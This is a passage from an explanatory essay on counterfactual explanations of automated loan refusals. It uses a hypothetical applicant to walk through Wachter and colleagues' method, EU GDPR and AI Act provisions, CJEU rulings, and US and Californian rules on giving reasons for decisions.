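Here x is the person's real inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, and Σ means adding up over all the inputs. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, measures how much that input typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts euros and missed payments on a common scale. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

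If the MAD is 0.8 for income and 1 for missed payments, raising Dora's income by 0.5 is a distance of about 0.6 and removing the missed payment is a distance of 1, so the explanation would be about her income. If the bank's applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD of 0.4, the income distance would be 1.25 and the explanation would be about the missed payment, even though Dora and the model were the same.

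Both explanations are true, since without the missed payment she would have scored 6. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason. A bank that sends only one can pick the one least likely to cause it trouble. If Dora's letter mentions only her income, she may never discover that the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake.

### Changes that people can't make

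Dora can't undo a missed payment. She wants recourse, which means the ability to get a different decision by changing something within her power. Engineers can look for recourse by holding fixed the inputs a person can't change, but the result may be useless in practice. With three missed payments, Dora would need an income of €65,000, more than twice what she earns.

An impossible change can still be worth knowing about. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that predicted law students' results from their earlier grades, LSAT score and race. To receive an average prediction, one student would have had to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT and be white. The student can't change their race, but learning that it affected the prediction gives them a strong reason to contest it.

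For another student, the explanation from the same model mentioned only a higher LSAT score. So if one person's explanation leaves out race, that doesn't prove the model ignores it. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to test a model for racial bias.

Inputs can also be connected in real life. If the bank also counted years in the same job, Dora might gain points by moving to a better-paid job but lose them for being new there. The method doesn't model such connections, which matters much more if she is planning a career than if she is looking for errors in her data.

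### Advice that expires

Suppose that a year later Dora earns €35,000 and applies again. Meanwhile, the bank has raised the penalty for a missed payment from 3 to 4. Her score is now 7 − 4 = 3, and the bank refuses her a second time, even though the advice was correct when she received it.

Wachter and colleagues suggest two remedies. The bank could judge her next application with the old model, or it could promise her the loan if she meets the stated condition within a fixed period. Either would make the advice dependable, but at some risk to the bank, because the old model may no longer be accurate by the time she reapplies. The bank will therefore want to keep the period short.

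The bank must also either calculate the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model. Otherwise nobody can work out later what would have changed the outcome.

### A true explanation of a bad rule

Suppose the bank took 3 points from anyone whose surname had more than eight letters. "With a shorter surname, you would have got the loan" would then be just as true as the statement about income. A counterfactual shows that an input made a difference, but not that the bank had a good reason to use it.

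An explanation would expose the surname rule because the rule is absurd, but an applicant has less reason to question a rule about income or missed payments, which sounds sensible. To justify the missed-payments rule, the bank would have to show that missed payments predict trouble repaying, that 3 points is a reasonable penalty, and that the rule doesn't unlawfully disadvantage some group. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues in its subtitle for "justifiable" AI.

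### What EU data protection law gives an applicant

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

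Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues took the view that Article 15 required only a general description of the system, and concluded that the GDPR gave little support for any of their three aims for explanations. Two judgments have since changed the legal position.

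The first ruling came from the EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), and concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. SCHUFA sends its scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. Otherwise, an applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the agency could have said it hadn't decided anything and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

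The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who nearly always follows the score. It probably doesn't help an applicant whose loan officer weighed the score against other information.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the second judgment. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses credit by automated means, had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

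An expert for the Austrian court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice took a different approach:

- Merely handing over a formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
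- The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't excuse itself by pointing out that the calculation is complicated.
- It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't rule out access to trade secrets as a general matter, as Austria's did.

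The words "actually applied" matter because post hoc explanations can misrepresent how the system reached its decision. A company that gave a plausible but false reason would not meet this standard. The customer would rarely be able to tell, but an authority with access to the model could test the stated reason.

The judges also said that the information is mainly meant to let a person express her view and contest the decision. Two of Dora's three aims therefore have firmer legal support than in 2017. The third, help with her next application, is still mostly up to the bank, which could provide it by giving her a counterfactual that she can act on.

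### What happens after she objects

The GDPR doesn't specify how a company must reconsider a decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- a person decides afresh and ignores the software;
- a person decides, taking into account the software's output, the applicant's objections or both;
- a person checks the data and the processing, and the software decides again;
- the software decides again with nobody involved.

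An explanation of the original decision is least useful in the first case, because the new decision doesn't depend on the original one. In the first two cases, the applicant also loses the protection of Article 22 for the new decision, which is no longer solely automated. If the loan officer confirms the refusal, Dora may have fewer rights than she had before.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt how effective a right to explanation would be, partly because the word "solely" in Article 22 excludes so many decisions. The rule that Article 22 replaced had almost no effect in practice. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, will exclude fewer loan decisions. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if only in part, the consumer can ask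 for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review.

The GDPR may change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states' governments agreed their position on a set of amendments on 21 October 2026. The amendments were not yet law in late October, and according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position. Under one amendment, described in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat an access request as excessive if it can show that the person meant to abuse the right of access, for example by sending many near-identical requests purely to harm the company.

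But workers investigating the same software would naturally send similar access requests. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which expects the European Commission's original proposal to weaken employees' data rights.

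### Three audiences in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including most software that scores people's credit, selects job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. Its provisions differ for the organisation that uses the system, the person who oversees it and the person affected.

| Article | Who it serves | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
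| 13 | The deployer, here Dora's bank | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks, and how to interpret its output |
| 14 | The overseer, here the loan officer | The means to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output |
| 86 | The affected person, here Dora | A clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

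Article 14 mostly covers how developers design the system, but a well-designed override button won't help an officer who can't tell when to use it, as participants in the heart-sound experiment often couldn't. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight also depends on relationships between people, including between professionals and the people they decide about. She warns that software that seems certain may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. A loan officer who talks to Dora may learn about the stay in hospital, which wouldn't be in any instruction manual.

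Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. But it applies only if Dora believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right. It also doesn't require the bank to tell her what she could change.

EU law is more specific about online platforms. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes what the Digital Services Act requires a platform to tell someone whose post or account it restricts: the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. The same list would be a good template for explaining a loan refusal. But even with a fixed list, platforms differ greatly in what they submit to the public database of these explanations.

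The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, negotiators agreed on December 2027 for systems in listed areas and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* gives the exact dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and includes employment among the listed areas.

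Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and Dora would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law applies whether software or a person made the decision, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that it was automated. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rules suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

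The commentary also describes ways for a lender to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Invented averages show how much this choice can matter to Dora.

| | Dora | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from income | 6 | 5.2 | 9 |
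| Points from missed payments | −3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Dora's shortfall on income | | None | 3 |
| Dora's shortfall on missed payments | | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Her missed payment is the only reason under the first method, but her income comes first under the second. Because there are just two inputs, the second letter could list both, but a lender with 20 inputs and room for four reasons might leave out something important to her.

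The reasons US lenders must give for a refusal are more useful for contesting the decision than for planning the next application. From "missed payment", Dora learns what to check, but not that €5,000 more income would have been enough. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

### California's rules on automated decisions

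California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. People can ask how the system used their personal information and what role its output played in the decision. They can also sometimes opt out of the automated decision, but a business can often refuse if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

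The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business can't avoid them just by having someone click "approve". Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is similar to asking whether a loan officer has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

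Dora might still gain little from these rules if she lived in California. The state's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks collect, because a federal law already governs it. She would mainly have to rely on the federal right to reasons.

### Would explanations reveal too much?

Companies object that explanations could expose trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals are less likely to do this than a full description of the model, if there is a reasonable limit on how many a company must give.

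With a very simple model, that limit would have to be low. Suppose another refused applicant has two missed payments, and the bank tells him that an income of €50,000 would have been enough. If he compares letters with Dora, they can work out that each missed payment raises the income required by €15,000. If they also know that the bank only adds up points for these two inputs, they have its whole approval rule. With 20 inputs, they would need about 20 suitable letters, and with a neural network they would need far more.

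But the risk of a competitor learning something doesn't settle whether Dora may know why she can't have a loan. The Court of Justice's solution is to show the disputed material to an authority first. This seems sensible, although it is slow and expensive for a contract worth €10 a month. A bank that chose a points table could also simply publish the table.

The second worry is that people will game the rules, but some changes people make to raise their scores are real improvements. If Dora pays her bills on time because the bank rewards it, she has probably become a safer borrower. Keeping the rules secret protects a weak model only until applicants guess them. A bank can discourage tricks by checking inputs that are easy to fake, or by using ones that are harder to fake.

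Secrecy is more reasonable in fraud detection. If an insurer announced that it investigates every claim above €1,000, dishonest customers would claim €999. The insurer could still tell an honest customer which facts it relied on when it refused her claim, without publishing the threshold.

### Do people want a hearing more than an explanation?

A more fundamental objection is that people mainly want a fair outcome and someone to listen to them. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work targets for students. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who could comment beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who couldn't comment did.

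That result supports the objection, but it also shows the danger that a bank could make applicants feel better by offering them a meeting at which nobody can change the decision.

In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested some of these effects separately by showing 267 people imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made people feel properly informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. The participants had no real loan at stake, and their views of fairness don't show whether the decisions were good. Still, the result suggests that an explanation and a chance to object have different effects, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

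A hearing also works better with an explanation. If Dora doesn't know about the missed payment, she may spend the meeting describing her good salary. An explanation that gives the payment's date lets her bring the bank statement. But a hearing can itself be unfair, because loan officers may be more easily persuaded by applicants like themselves.

Neither helps people who don't ask. If the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment for 500 customers and only Dora complained, correcting her record would leave 499 others wrong. When a challenge succeeds, the bank should have its engineers look for the same error in other cases.

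### One letter for Dora

A bank could serve all three of Dora's aims with a short letter:

- "You scored 3 points and needed 4. We used your income of €30,000 and one missed payment."
- "Your phone company reported the missed payment in March. Without it, you would have scored 6. If the report is wrong, send us proof and we will correct it."
- "With the missed payment, an income of €35,000 would have been enough. We will apply the same rule if you reapply within six months."
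- "If you think we should decide differently, contact the person named below by 30 June. She did not make the first decision and can change it."

Leslie and Briggs (2021), in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a workbook based on guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, treat the last item as a separate type of explanation. This "responsibility explanation" tells people who is accountable and whom to ask for a human review. They also list explanations of fairness, safety and wider effects, which would be too long for Dora's letter. The bank could publish those once, including how often it wrongly refuses people in each group, and put the address at the bottom of the letter.
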